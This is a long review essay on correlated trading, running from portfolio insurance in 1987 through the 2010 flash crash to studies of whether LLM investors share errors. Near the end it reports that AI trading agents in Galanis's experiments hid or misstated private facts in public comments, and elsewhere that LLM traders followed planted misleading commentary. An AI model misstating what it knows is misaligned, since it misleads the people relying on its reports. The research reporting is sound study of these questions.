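Large investors in the 1980s could buy "portfolio insurance", a service meant to limit their losses if the market fell. A computer model calculated how much an investor should hold in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market, with fewer shares the further the market fell (Carlson, 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*).

Suppose a pension fund has $100 million and never wants to have less than $80 million. Under a simple rule, it holds $3 of shares for every $1 above that floor, so it starts with $60 million in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the fund is worth $94 million. That is $14 million above the floor, so it should now hold only $42 million in shares. It still has $54 million in shares, so it sells $12 million. A thousand such funds would sell $12 billion between them, whatever their managers thought the shares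 were worth, and those sales would push prices down further and trigger more selling.

On October 12, 1987, a week before the crash, the Wall Street Journal reported concerns that portfolio insurance could turn a decline into a rout. Later that week, a proposed tax change and bad trade figures helped push the S&P 500 down more than 9% for the week. By Friday evening, portfolio insurers had sold less than their models recommended, and some institutions had guessed this and sold ahead of them.

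On October 19, 1987, the S&P 500 fell about 20%. Futures on the index, which are contracts whose value follows it, fell 29%. Portfolio insurers mostly traded futures because they were cheaper to trade than shares, and they made roughly 40% of that day's futures sales, excluding sales by market makers, who buy and sell all day. Other traders bought the underpriced futures and sold the underlying shares, which spread the fall to the New York Stock Exchange. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) calls this explanation the Cascade Theory and describes it as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash.

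Regulators never agreed on how much portfolio insurance contributed to the 1987 crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) thought it had done harm, partly because other investors couldn't tell how much more selling the models would trigger and so were less willing to buy. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the portfolio insurers traded, concluded that their sales were only one source of selling and could not explain the size of the crash. The exchange had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the acting head of the futures regulator was even more sceptical, saying that the trades of large futures holders did not fit the theory.

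About 60% of the futures sales also came from sellers other than portfolio insurers. The economist Robert Shiller surveyed market participants soon after the crash, and many told him that they had reacted more to falling prices than to any particular news, which means they were following much the same rule as the programs without using a computer.

### August 2007: separate models, the same shares

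Quantitative hedge funds use statistical models to pick hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to sell short. Selling short means borrowing a share and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. A fund that buys and sells short in equal amounts should be little affected by whether the whole market rises or falls. Yet in the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable of these funds lost large sums within days.

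The funds kept their records secret, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) simulates a very simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The paper also calculates the returns at 8:1 leverage, with $4 of purchases and $4 of short sales for every $1 of the fund's own money.

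| August 2007 | Simulated strategy | At 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

In 2006 the unleveraged strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation of about half a percent. Wednesday's loss was more than five times that, on a day when the overall market rose.

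Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps because it needed cash to cover losses on mortgages. Selling the shares it owned pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares it had shorted pushed their prices up. Every fund with similar positions lost money on both. Many then reduced their own positions, from caution or because their lenders insisted, which caused further losses. Friday's rebound is the best evidence for this account, because bad news about the companies would have lowered prices for longer. A leveraged fund that kept all its positions would have lost under 2% over the week, while one that closed them on Thursday evening would have lost about a quarter of its money.

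The funds could end up with the same shares without copying one another, because they had searched the same historical data for patterns that had made money, and many used risk models from the same few suppliers. In July, there were therefore far fewer separate judgments than funds. Of the three cases, this is the closest to monoculture.

The losses are weak evidence of whether the models were good at picking shares. Khandani and Lo imagine a strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and shorts those with even ones. If several big funds followed it and one closed its positions, the others would lose money, even though the strategy contained no information that could be wrong.

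Borrowing made it dangerous for funds to use similar strategies. As more money went into these strategies, the simulated strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. To match the return that 2:1 leverage produced in 1998, a fund would have needed almost 9:1 leverage in 2007. The simulation showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse.

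Nobody outside the industry knows which fund sold first, or whether it was forced to. Khandani and Lo asked readers to be sceptical of their first study because it relied on one simple strategy and no inside information. Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to revise the timing, finding a short burst of selling on the morning of August 1 and a longer one on August 6, a day before the losses in the first study. They also concluded that firms that normally trade against such moves had withdrawn their money starting on August 8. That makes the shared positions somewhat less important, since prices would have fallen less if those firms had stayed.

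### May 6, 2010: programs reacting to programs

The flash crash began with an ordinary decision by a mutual fund company to protect itself against a fall in share prices. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company started a program at 2:32 p.m. in New York to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

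High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers, but they rarely hold anything for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, so they could not have absorbed 75,000. The high-frequency traders soon began selling to one another. In one 14-second stretch, according to official figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

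This mattered because the selling program was designed to sell more when trading volume was high. At 9% of volume, trading of 27,000 contracts would allow it to sell about 2,400 more, twelve times the number those trades had absorbed.

By 2:45 p.m. the futures had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and offers to buy were down to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and the futures rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The prices of many individual shares and funds moved further. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

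Investigators still disagree about the blame:

- The data firm Nanex argued that the mutual fund's program never sold directly to waiting buyers, and so could not have driven the price down in the way the official report described. Menkveld and Yueshen later found that about half of its orders did sell at whatever price was available.
- In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower traders. Their later version is more cautious, and mainly reports that these firms traded in the same way during the crash as on the three days before.
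- In 2015, according to Encyclopedia.pub, American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao with fraud and manipulation, partly over thousands of futures orders that he had placed shortly before the crash.

The most useful finding here is that fast traders behaved as usual, so someone who tested each program alone on a calm day might have found nothing wrong.

### Ordinary days

Three bad episodes in 23 years are a poor guide to what trading programs usually do. *Rise of the Machines* (2014), by Alain Chaboud and three co-authors, tested directly whether programs act alike. It used records from a large currency exchange that labelled each order as made by a human or a computer. If programs place half the orders and orders are matched at random, a quarter of trades should have programs on both sides. The share will be lower if the programs all want to buy at the same moment, because then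 they can't trade with one another.

Chaboud and his co-authors found fewer trades between programs than chance would produce, so the programs were more alike than the human traders. Yet in an early draft they found no sign that this similarity made exchange rates more volatile, and in the published version they found that on average it did not make the market work worse. Prices became more consistent with one another.

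One likely reason is that many of the programs were looking for the same simple pricing errors. If a euro buys $1.20 and a dollar buys 100 yen, a euro should buy 120 yen. If it buys 121, every well-designed program makes the same trade, which brings the prices back into line. Acting alike does harm when people share an error, but these programs were mostly trading on real price discrepancies.

Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied the cost of trading in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011). In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began updating its price quotes automatically, a few companies at a time, which made it easier for programs to trade those companies' shares. For large companies, more algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell. The effect for small companies was unclear. Share prices were mostly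 rising in those years, and the researchers warned that programs might be less helpful in a falling market.

In *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), Jonathan Brogaard, Hendershott and Ryan Riordan asked whether fast traders push prices towards the right level or away from it. They found that these traders mostly bought before lasting rises and sold before lasting falls, and traded against movements that soon reversed. This was true even on the most volatile days. The study's data covered trades on NASDAQ's own exchanges, which handled only about a third of trading in NASDAQ-listed shares in 2010, according to Kirilenko and colleagues.

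These benefits are real, but the fast traders were only a few seconds ahead of the market, which does not help a chip maker plan a factory. Weller's evidence suggests that algorithmic trading discourages the slower research that would help with such a decision.

### How alike were human investors?

People also have reasons to act alike, and the fear of looking foolish is a strong one. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled it in *Herd Behavior and Investment* in 1990. Some managers in their model are able and some are not, and nobody knows which. Able managers tend to see the same evidence, because they are seeing something true, while the others see random noise. Employers therefore think a manager is more likely to be one of the bad ones if she disagrees with a colleague.

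Suppose a professional investor concludes from her own research that a chip maker's shares are overpriced, but a colleague has already bought them. If she buys too and the shares fall, her employers may conclude that two able people were unlucky. If she stays out and the shares rise, she looks incompetent. She may well buy, and the price then won't reflect her research.

Two studies from the 1990s found modest herding among professional investors. A 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny covered 769 American funds, mostly pension funds. Assuming that funds overall bought as often as they sold, about 52.7% of the funds trading a typical share in a typical quarter were on the same side, after allowing for chance. In 1999, Russ Wermers found a slightly higher figure for mutual funds, equivalent to about 53.4%. Both studies found more herding in the shares of small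 companies.

The measure counts trades over three months, so it would miss a panic that lasted a day, and it can't separate copying from a sensible response to the same news. It would also miss a hundred funds that have all held the chip maker for five years because they share the same mistaken view, since they made no trades. So these figures suggest that fund managers did not usually trade as a herd, but they do not show that the managers' errors were independent.

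### A shared thesis in 2026

In a recent case, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay on the future of AI and then started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, to invest based on its ideas. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports that the fund had reached $45 billion in capital, concentrated on memory chips and data centres, and that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own.

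In July 2026 traders began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, and some memory-chip shares fell by 30%. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, expecting it to have to sell. When its banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to raise the money, which pushed prices down further. At the end of the month it sold most of its public holdings to the hedge fund Citadel at more than 10% below market value. It lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year.

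The damage spread to other firms, much as it had in 2007. Jane Street, a trading firm with money in the fund, lost about $15 billion that month (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). Bets on Asian shares also contributed to the loss. The firm then reduced risk in other strategies as well as in those that had lost money. In August the SEC asked banks for information about the fund's trading (Fortune, 2026), although such an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing.

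Future Nexus' *The Real AI Risk Isn't Superintelligence. It's Sameness* (2026) blames the episode on shared thinking: people read the same essay, bought the same companies and borrowed to do it. That may be true, but the news reports are better evidence of the danger of one large fund borrowing too much. To show that the essay made investors act alike, we would need to know why the others bought. The rivals who bet against the fund clearly disagreed with it, at least about where prices would go next. Nothing in the reports suggests that an AI model made the decisions.

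### What carries over to language models

The 2007 episode is probably the most relevant to investing with LLMs. Models that learn from much the same text could lead investors to buy the same shares, as the same price history led the hedge funds to do, and nobody would notice until one investor had to sell. Future Nexus reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that AI agents might respond similarly to similar prompts and make stressed markets more volatile. How much the agents would sell depends heavily on how much their owners had borrowed.

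LLMs may also be better than the old programs at avoiding a crash. The mutual fund's program in 2010 had no way to assess whether to keep selling when few buyers were left. An AI agent could check the news, find no reason for the fall in prices, and stop selling or even start buying. This would help most if some agents did so while others were still selling.

The older programs did little or nothing to estimate what a company was worth. Portfolio insurers sold because prices had fallen, and high-frequency traders predicted prices only a few seconds ahead. LLMs do value companies. If a widely used one valued the chip maker's shares at $108 when they were worth $100, the price could settle near $108 without a crash and stay there until the company reported disappointing results.

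Prices recovered much of their losses within days in 2007 and within minutes in 2010, presumably because some investors had their own estimates of what the shares were worth and saw that they had become cheap. If those investors had all been using the same mistaken model, $108 would have looked about right to them.

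## Do different AI models make the same investment judgments?

Investors who use AI can choose different models. One company's model might value the chip maker's shares at $108 and a rival's might value them at $93, in which case the two errors would largely cancel. Several research teams have measured how much models from different companies agree by having them trade, answer test questions and recommend shares. The models agree much more than independent judges would, but it is less clear how much of this agreement is shared error.

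### Seven models trading one asset

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. Each scenario described the gap between an asset's price and its true value, along with recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its trades.

They then split each model's trades into two parts. Suppose a model usually buys one share for every $2 by which the asset is underpriced. If the price is $100 and the true value is $120, it should buy ten shares. If it buys thirteen, the first ten are "corrective", because they push the price towards the true value. The other three might be a response to a rising trend, an analyst's enthusiasm or nothing in particular. In a large market, these extra trades matter only if the models tend to make the same ones.

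The models largely shared them. The leftover part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. Dividing the second figure by the first implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so averaging even a very large number of these models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent judges.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar leftovers. Ross and colleagues measured capability with two general tests, neither about finance. Capability was a significant predictor of similarity on both tests, but being made by the same company was not. They concluded that using models from more companies "does not address the dominant driver" of shared failures.

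Seven models are too few to support that conclusion. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model affects more than a quarter of the data. There is even less evidence on the effect of sharing a company. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, and a real effect could easily go unnoticed.

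Capable models may also look more alike because they trade more consistently. One model on the list has only three billion parameters, very small by current standards, and if it trades erratically, it will correlate poorly with all the others. The leftovers are not necessarily mistakes either, since a model that buys more after a favorable analyst report may be right to do so.

### When every trader reads the same commentary

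Ross and colleagues also built a simulated market for a single asset. Its true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through the simulation and fell to $90 two-thirds of the way through. LLM traders shared the market with "noise traders", who bought and sold at random.

The more LLM traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When they made up the whole market, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it responded most cautiously to a mispriced asset.

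The researchers then showed every trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the trader's value estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower figure. A trader who believed the comments would value a $120 asset at about $92 to $96 and sell it at $100. In markets made up entirely of LLM traders, errors rose to five to seven times the level in markets with only noise traders. Every order had moved the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with the misleading comments only 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

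Both results depend heavily on the experiment's design. The simulation gave traders a fairly good estimate of the true value, so it tested whether models act on a valuation, not whether they can produce one. The misleading comments then included instructions to ignore that estimate. Human traders might have obeyed too, but the study included none for comparison. Each market also contained only one family of models, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture of families would have resisted better.

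There is some evidence that models differ in how easily others sway them. *Fin-Bias* (2026) tested models on analysts' reports about companies and found that seeing the analyst's rating made the models' own ratings more alike. When the researchers swapped in a fake rating, the models followed it between 10% and 60% of the time, depending on the model.

### Ten copies of one model

The extreme case is a crowd in which everyone uses the same model. Begin and colleagues set up a prediction market with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, as the traders. In a prediction market, traders bet on answers, and the prices serve as estimates of each answer's probability. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so together they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters.

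The market of ten copies chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone, a difference well within the margin of error. The nine extra copies did not improve accuracy, and neither did another thirty. The correlation between models from four different developers was about 0.40.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the agreement among copies to preference training. This step usually comes after a model has learned from text and from examples of good answers. Developers show it pairs of answers and train it towards the one that people, or another model, preferred. The researchers compared models before and after this step:

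| Model | Error correlation before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The Princeton result is the least reliable because that model was right only 54% of the time beforehand, when guessing would have scored 50%, so its errors were nearly random. The Tulu models are better evidence. The same training that made copies of the larger one more alike also raised their accuracy from 68% to 78%.

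These models were small, and the questions were not financial. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, which probably makes shared errors more common than usual. The before-and-after comparison also used copies of one model at a time, so it helps explain why a thousand accounts running the same model would agree, but it is much weaker evidence about why Claude and Gemini would agree with each other.

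### The same wrong answers

Much larger samples exist for ordinary test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 mostly open models on a harder test, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

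Agreement was two to seven percentage points higher when the same company had made both models. It was also higher for more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs. So this study supports Ross and colleagues on capability but not on companies, and its evidence on companies is far better than theirs. Company labels can also be misleading. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, so a customer who consulted both would in effect have had one opinion. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

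Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which firms used LLMs to rank 60 real résumés. Firms hired the best people, as judged by human raters, when each used a recent model from a different company. These models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did, but they were also more accurate, and the accuracy mattered more than the agreement. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

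Two models may choose the same wrong answer because it looks very plausible, as two strangers might, so chance may be the wrong standard for judging their agreement. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same test data, allowing for how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong answer was. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

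Jo and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their adjustment. They had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the question as hard. This makes monoculture hardest to measure where it is strongest. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked almost unrelated, and their similarity reappeared only as other companies' models were added. In the larger and more varied collection of open models, the remaining similarities tracked the models' developers, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some real monoculture.

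An error shared by several models does the same harm to an investor who averages their answers, whether or not the question was hard. But difficulty matters a great deal when comparing models with people, because people also struggle with hard questions.

That problem affects the most striking comparison with human forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 real events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without expressing a view on any event.

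Spiro also removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. On the rest, GPT-4o and Gemini did barely better than someone who always answers 50%. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect outcomes these models could not foresee, and the gap between models and people is probably smaller than it looks.

### What the models recommend

An investor cares less about test questions than about what the models say to buy. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, began asking in August 2025 and collected the answers every day. They asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for a portfolio of shares that would beat the market over a year, or had them manage an existing one. The models mostly chose large companies whose shares had recently done well. Altiorem's *AI managed household portfolios*, a summary of the paper, gives the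 details:

- Chip companies made up 40.9% of the portfolios on average.
- ChatGPT 5.0 recommended about twenty shares and put 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia.
- Gemini typically held only four or five shares.
- The companies chosen had an average of 156,800 news articles each, against 16,500 for companies in general, and were about fifteen times as large.

Carlin and colleagues conclude that the models choose shares mainly by how much media attention a company gets. The two are clearly associated, but the cause is harder to establish because large, successful companies attract both reporters and investors. Most index funds would also look heavily tilted towards large companies by this comparison. The share invested in chip companies is more informative, because the portfolios' mix of industries was very different from the S&P 500's.

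The question was how to beat the market, which also invited this kind of answer, because a fund that tracks the market can't beat it. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, studied GPT-5.2's advice to ordinary households and found that following it would lead people to shift towards diversified share funds, hold fewer shares as they age and build larger savings. A portfolio with a fifth of its money in Nvidia is therefore not the model's advice to everyone.

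People who use the same model can still get different advice if they word their prompts differently. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended different shareholdings to men and women, and that two-thirds of the difference came from what they wrote. The rest came from the model responding to gender when the prompts were otherwise identical. But advice that varies with wording doesn't necessarily reflect any local knowledge.

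In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested what models prefer when the evidence is balanced. For each of 427 large American companies, they gave six models equally strong invented arguments for buying and selling, and asked each model for a decision ten times. The preference score is the difference between the number of buys and sells, divided by ten, so nine buys and one sell give 0.8. A model choosing at random, equally likely to buy or sell, would average about 0.25.

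On a measure of how strongly a model leans toward buying or selling, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest. GPT-4.1 had much weaker preferences, at 0.43 and 0.40. Four of the six models had significantly different scores across company sizes, mostly higher for larger companies. Lee and colleagues read this as a preference for large companies, but their formula ignores the direction, so nine sells and one buy give 0.8, the same as nine buys and one sell.

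The sector results have the same limitation. DeepSeek's leanings were firmest on technology companies, Llama 4 Scout's on energy and Qwen3's on utilities. This suggests some variety, but two models with firm leanings on technology could completely agree or disagree.

The experiment's results also conflict with the household portfolios. When given one argument that a rising share would keep rising and another that a fallen share would recover, most models chose the recovery. Yet the household portfolios were full of shares that had recently risen. Models may pick famous recent winners when they have to name shares themselves, but choose more cautiously when given both arguments. If so, a finding about which investments AI models prefer may apply only to the way the question was asked.

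New evidence often failed to change the models' decisions, which is a more worrying result for local knowledge. When arguments for a model's preferred side predicted a 5% price move and those against it predicted 15%, most of the models changed their decision less than 60% of the time. If a customer tells such a model something it doesn't know, the model may not take it into account. But the tested models are no longer current, and Lee and colleagues note that models trained to reason step by step might simply compare the numbers.

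### How similar is the advice to different clients?

Clients with very different lives may also get similar portfolios. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, debts and other circumstances varied independently. They asked four GPT models to divide each client's money among 20 products, such as savings accounts, bonds and index funds. They compared the portfolios using a measure that is 0 if two portfolios have no products in common and 1 if they hold the same products in the same amounts.

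Average similarity ranged from 0.26 for GPT-4o to 0.38 for GPT-5.4 Mini. GPT-5.4 scored 0.36, which means two clients chosen at random would have roughly 53% of their money in the same products. When GPT-5.4 had to search the web first, this overlap rose to about 60%. Similarity also rose for two of the other models but hardly changed for GPT-4o.

Half is not obviously too much, because sensible advice to most savers includes an index fund and some cash, and there were no human advisers for comparison. The reasons behind the portfolios are more open to criticism. The client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 88% of what determined GPT-4o's allocation to shares and 55% for GPT-5.4, while income had little effect. Two clients who call themselves "aggressive" may therefore get similar advice, even if only one could afford a large loss.

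### Evidence that models differ

Different models do not always give the same answers about investing. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) had GPT, Gemini and Llama complete an investor questionnaire 100 times each. All three mostly came out as moderate or moderately aggressive investors with long horizons, but most of their average answers differed by more than chance would explain.

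Models have differed more in trading contests. *Claude, make me rich* relays a Bloomberg report on Alpha Arena, a contest in which leading models traded American technology shares for two weeks. The models made "wildly different decisions when given identical instructions". Together they lost about a third of their money, and more than four-fifths of the portfolios ended with a loss.

So different trades are not enough to show that models bring different knowledge to a market. If one model buys the chip maker and another sells it, both without good reason, their trades cancel. That is better than a shared mistake, but the price is no better informed than if neither had traded.

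### Why models might agree

One explanation is that developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models may learn the same opinions and learn the most about the same companies. Spiro found some support for this in forecasts people made before ChatGPT existed. Across five subject areas, people's errors already followed a pattern similar to the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. This is consistent with models learning people's biases from their writing, but a correlation based on five points is weak evidence.

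A better test would hide the companies' names. If models favour Nvidia because it appears so often in their training text, the preference should weaken when the prompt contains only its accounts under an invented name. Researchers could also compare companies with similar size and past performance but very different amounts of news coverage. The most convincing test would train otherwise identical models on different text, which is expensive for large models but feasible for small ones.

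Shared training methods could produce agreement even among models trained on different data. The results on preference training are the best evidence for this, but they apply only within one model. Extending them would require measuring the correlation between different companies' models before and after preference training. If preference training makes Claude and Gemini alike, their judgments should differ more before it than after. Only the companies have the versions from before preference training, but researchers could run the same test on open models.

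Models may also agree because they are right. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches and found an average correlation of 0.943. Averaging the seven forecasts barely improved on a typical model. This agreement could reflect monoculture, but good forecasters should also give similar odds, because anyone who follows football closely knows which teams are stronger. Likewise, two perfect valuations of the chip maker would be identical.

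Convergence on the truth can't easily explain why models choose the same wrong answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) adjusted for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and still found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But their measure doesn't adjust for how difficult the questions are, so the objection from Jo and colleagues applies here too. Even ideal forecasters would sometimes make the same mistake because the best available evidence was misleading.

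AI models can differ in their forecasts and still be about equally accurate, at least in one small study. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 113 questions about world events. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts. Grok 4 and a smaller model that the researchers had trained specifically for forecasting differed more from the others but were about as accurate. The researchers suggest that Grok's initial training may have been unusual, but they did not test this.

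Models can also agree because they read the same information when they decide, as the traders did in the simulation with misleading comments. The rise in similarity when models use web search also suggests this cause. It is the easiest cause to test, because a researcher can give copies of one model different news sources and measure how much their recommendations differ.

For investing, the most useful evidence would be how the shares that many models recommend later perform. If the models agree because they are right, those shares should outperform those of similar companies. If they agree because of a common bias, the shares should do no better, or should rise while people follow the advice and then fall back. The household portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.7 percentage points over six months, but similar companies by only 0.6 points, which could easily be luck. That fits a shared bias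 towards famous companies slightly better than shared insight, but six months is a short time to judge portfolios with two-fifths of their money in one industry.

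## Can AI traders combine private information through prices?

AI models that share many errors could still form a useful market if each had different information. In Hayek's tin example, three firms each knew one figure, and the price of tin combined all three. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do the same by giving three of them different parts of the answer to a question, letting them trade, and checking whether the final price matched the whole answer.

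### Three traders and three facts

Agents could trade shares that paid £1 if an invented company's profits exceeded a million and nothing otherwise, so a price of £0.75 meant a 75% chance of profits above a million. The outcome depended on three facts, each equally likely to be true or false, such as whether sales in one country would pass a million. A program was always available to trade with the agents and raised the price as they bought.

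The agents took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. Under the program's pricing rule, an agent earns the most from a single trade, on average, by moving the price to its own estimate of the chance of Yes. The next agent can then work out from the price what the previous agent knew.

At the easiest of four levels, the answer is Yes if at least two of three facts are Yes. The first agent knows only that its own fact is Yes. There is a 75% chance that at least one of the other two is Yes, so it moves the price to 0.75. It would have chosen 0.25 if its fact were No, so the second agent can infer that the first fact is Yes. The second agent's own fact is also Yes, so it moves the price to 1.

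| Level | The answer is Yes if | The three facts | Correct final price | Final price if agents learn nothing from each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 1 | 0.75 |
| Medium | all three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | all three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 1 | 0.25 |
| Very hard | exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0 | 0.5 |

Each agent knows one fact at the first three levels and two at the fourth, which is the hardest. The agents know which facts the others hold, but not their content. According to a theorem that Galanis relies on, fully rational traders would eventually bring the price to the right answer at all four levels.

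In January 2026 Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, in twelve teams. In the median market, the final price implied a probability for the correct outcome of nearly 1 at the easy and medium levels, 0.73 at the hard level and 0.5 at the hardest, which is no better than chance. The averages were much worse than the medians because in some markets, including over 19% of those at the hardest level, the final price implied that the wrong answer was almost certain.

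The medium level is a weaker test than it seems, because the last agent to trade knows that its own fact is No, which settles the answer whatever the others know. The easy level is a better test, because agents who ignored one another would have stopped at 0.75. The 0.73 at the hard level may overstate the models' ability, since every market at a given level used the same facts. Weaker teams' prices drifted to about 0.75 at both the hard and the hardest level, although the right price was 1 at one level and 0 at the other.

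### A price that did not move

The hardest level is a version of the "dirty faces" puzzle. Three children have dirty faces, and each can see the others' faces but not her own. A teacher announces that at least one face is dirty, then asks each child in turn whether she knows if hers is. The first doesn't know. She would have known if she had seen two clean faces, so the other two learn that at least one of them has a dirty face. The second doesn't know either, but she would have known if the third child's face had been clean. The third child can therefore work out from the two answers that her own face is dirty.

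In the market, each agent knows the other two agents' facts but not its own. The first sees two Yes facts. The answer is Yes only if its own fact is No, so it sets the price at 0.5. The second also sees two Yes facts and leaves the price unchanged. The third should realise that if its own fact were No, the second would have known the answer and moved the price to 1. Its own fact must therefore be Yes, which makes the answer No, so the price should fall to 0. This requires the third agent to learn from a price that didn't change. When Galanis asked the models about the puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but nothing they wrote while trading suggests that they recognised it.

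In April 2026 he ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This table gives the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the correct price:

| Level | Four most capable teams, January 2026 | Stronger models, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The medium and hard levels differ only in the last agent's fact. If it is a No, the agent can answer alone, but if it is a Yes, the agent has to work out what the other two know, and the April models' success rate falls from 100% to 51%. At the hardest level, two-thirds of their markets ended near 0.5, the price that results when no agent learns anything from another. About 10% were confidently wrong, compared with 30% for all the January teams. Ending near 0.5 is safer for the traders than being confidently wrong, but it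 doesn't help anyone who wants to know the answer. Companies have released stronger models since April, which the September 2026 version of the paper does not test.

People find this kind of reasoning difficult too. Galanis cites Kneeland's 2015 estimate that 93% of people act rationally in a simple game, but only 44% can reason three steps deep about other players and 22% four steps. He also cites Page and Siemroth, who found that prices in 664 experimental markets with human traders reflected nearly all public information but less than half of what traders knew privately. AI agents may therefore be no worse at this than people. The comparison is rough because no people traded in Galanis's markets.

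In half the markets the agents could post public comments, and three honest comments would have settled the question. Yet allowing comments made no measurable difference to accuracy. The agents' private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40, and the agents hid or misstated their facts more often at the harder levels. Traders who compete for profit have reason to withhold information, but the first two agents were hardly more honest on their last turn, when honesty could no longer hurt their profits. Longer trading did not improve accuracy either, nor did giving the agents a summary of earlier markets.

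### Relying too much on one's own signal

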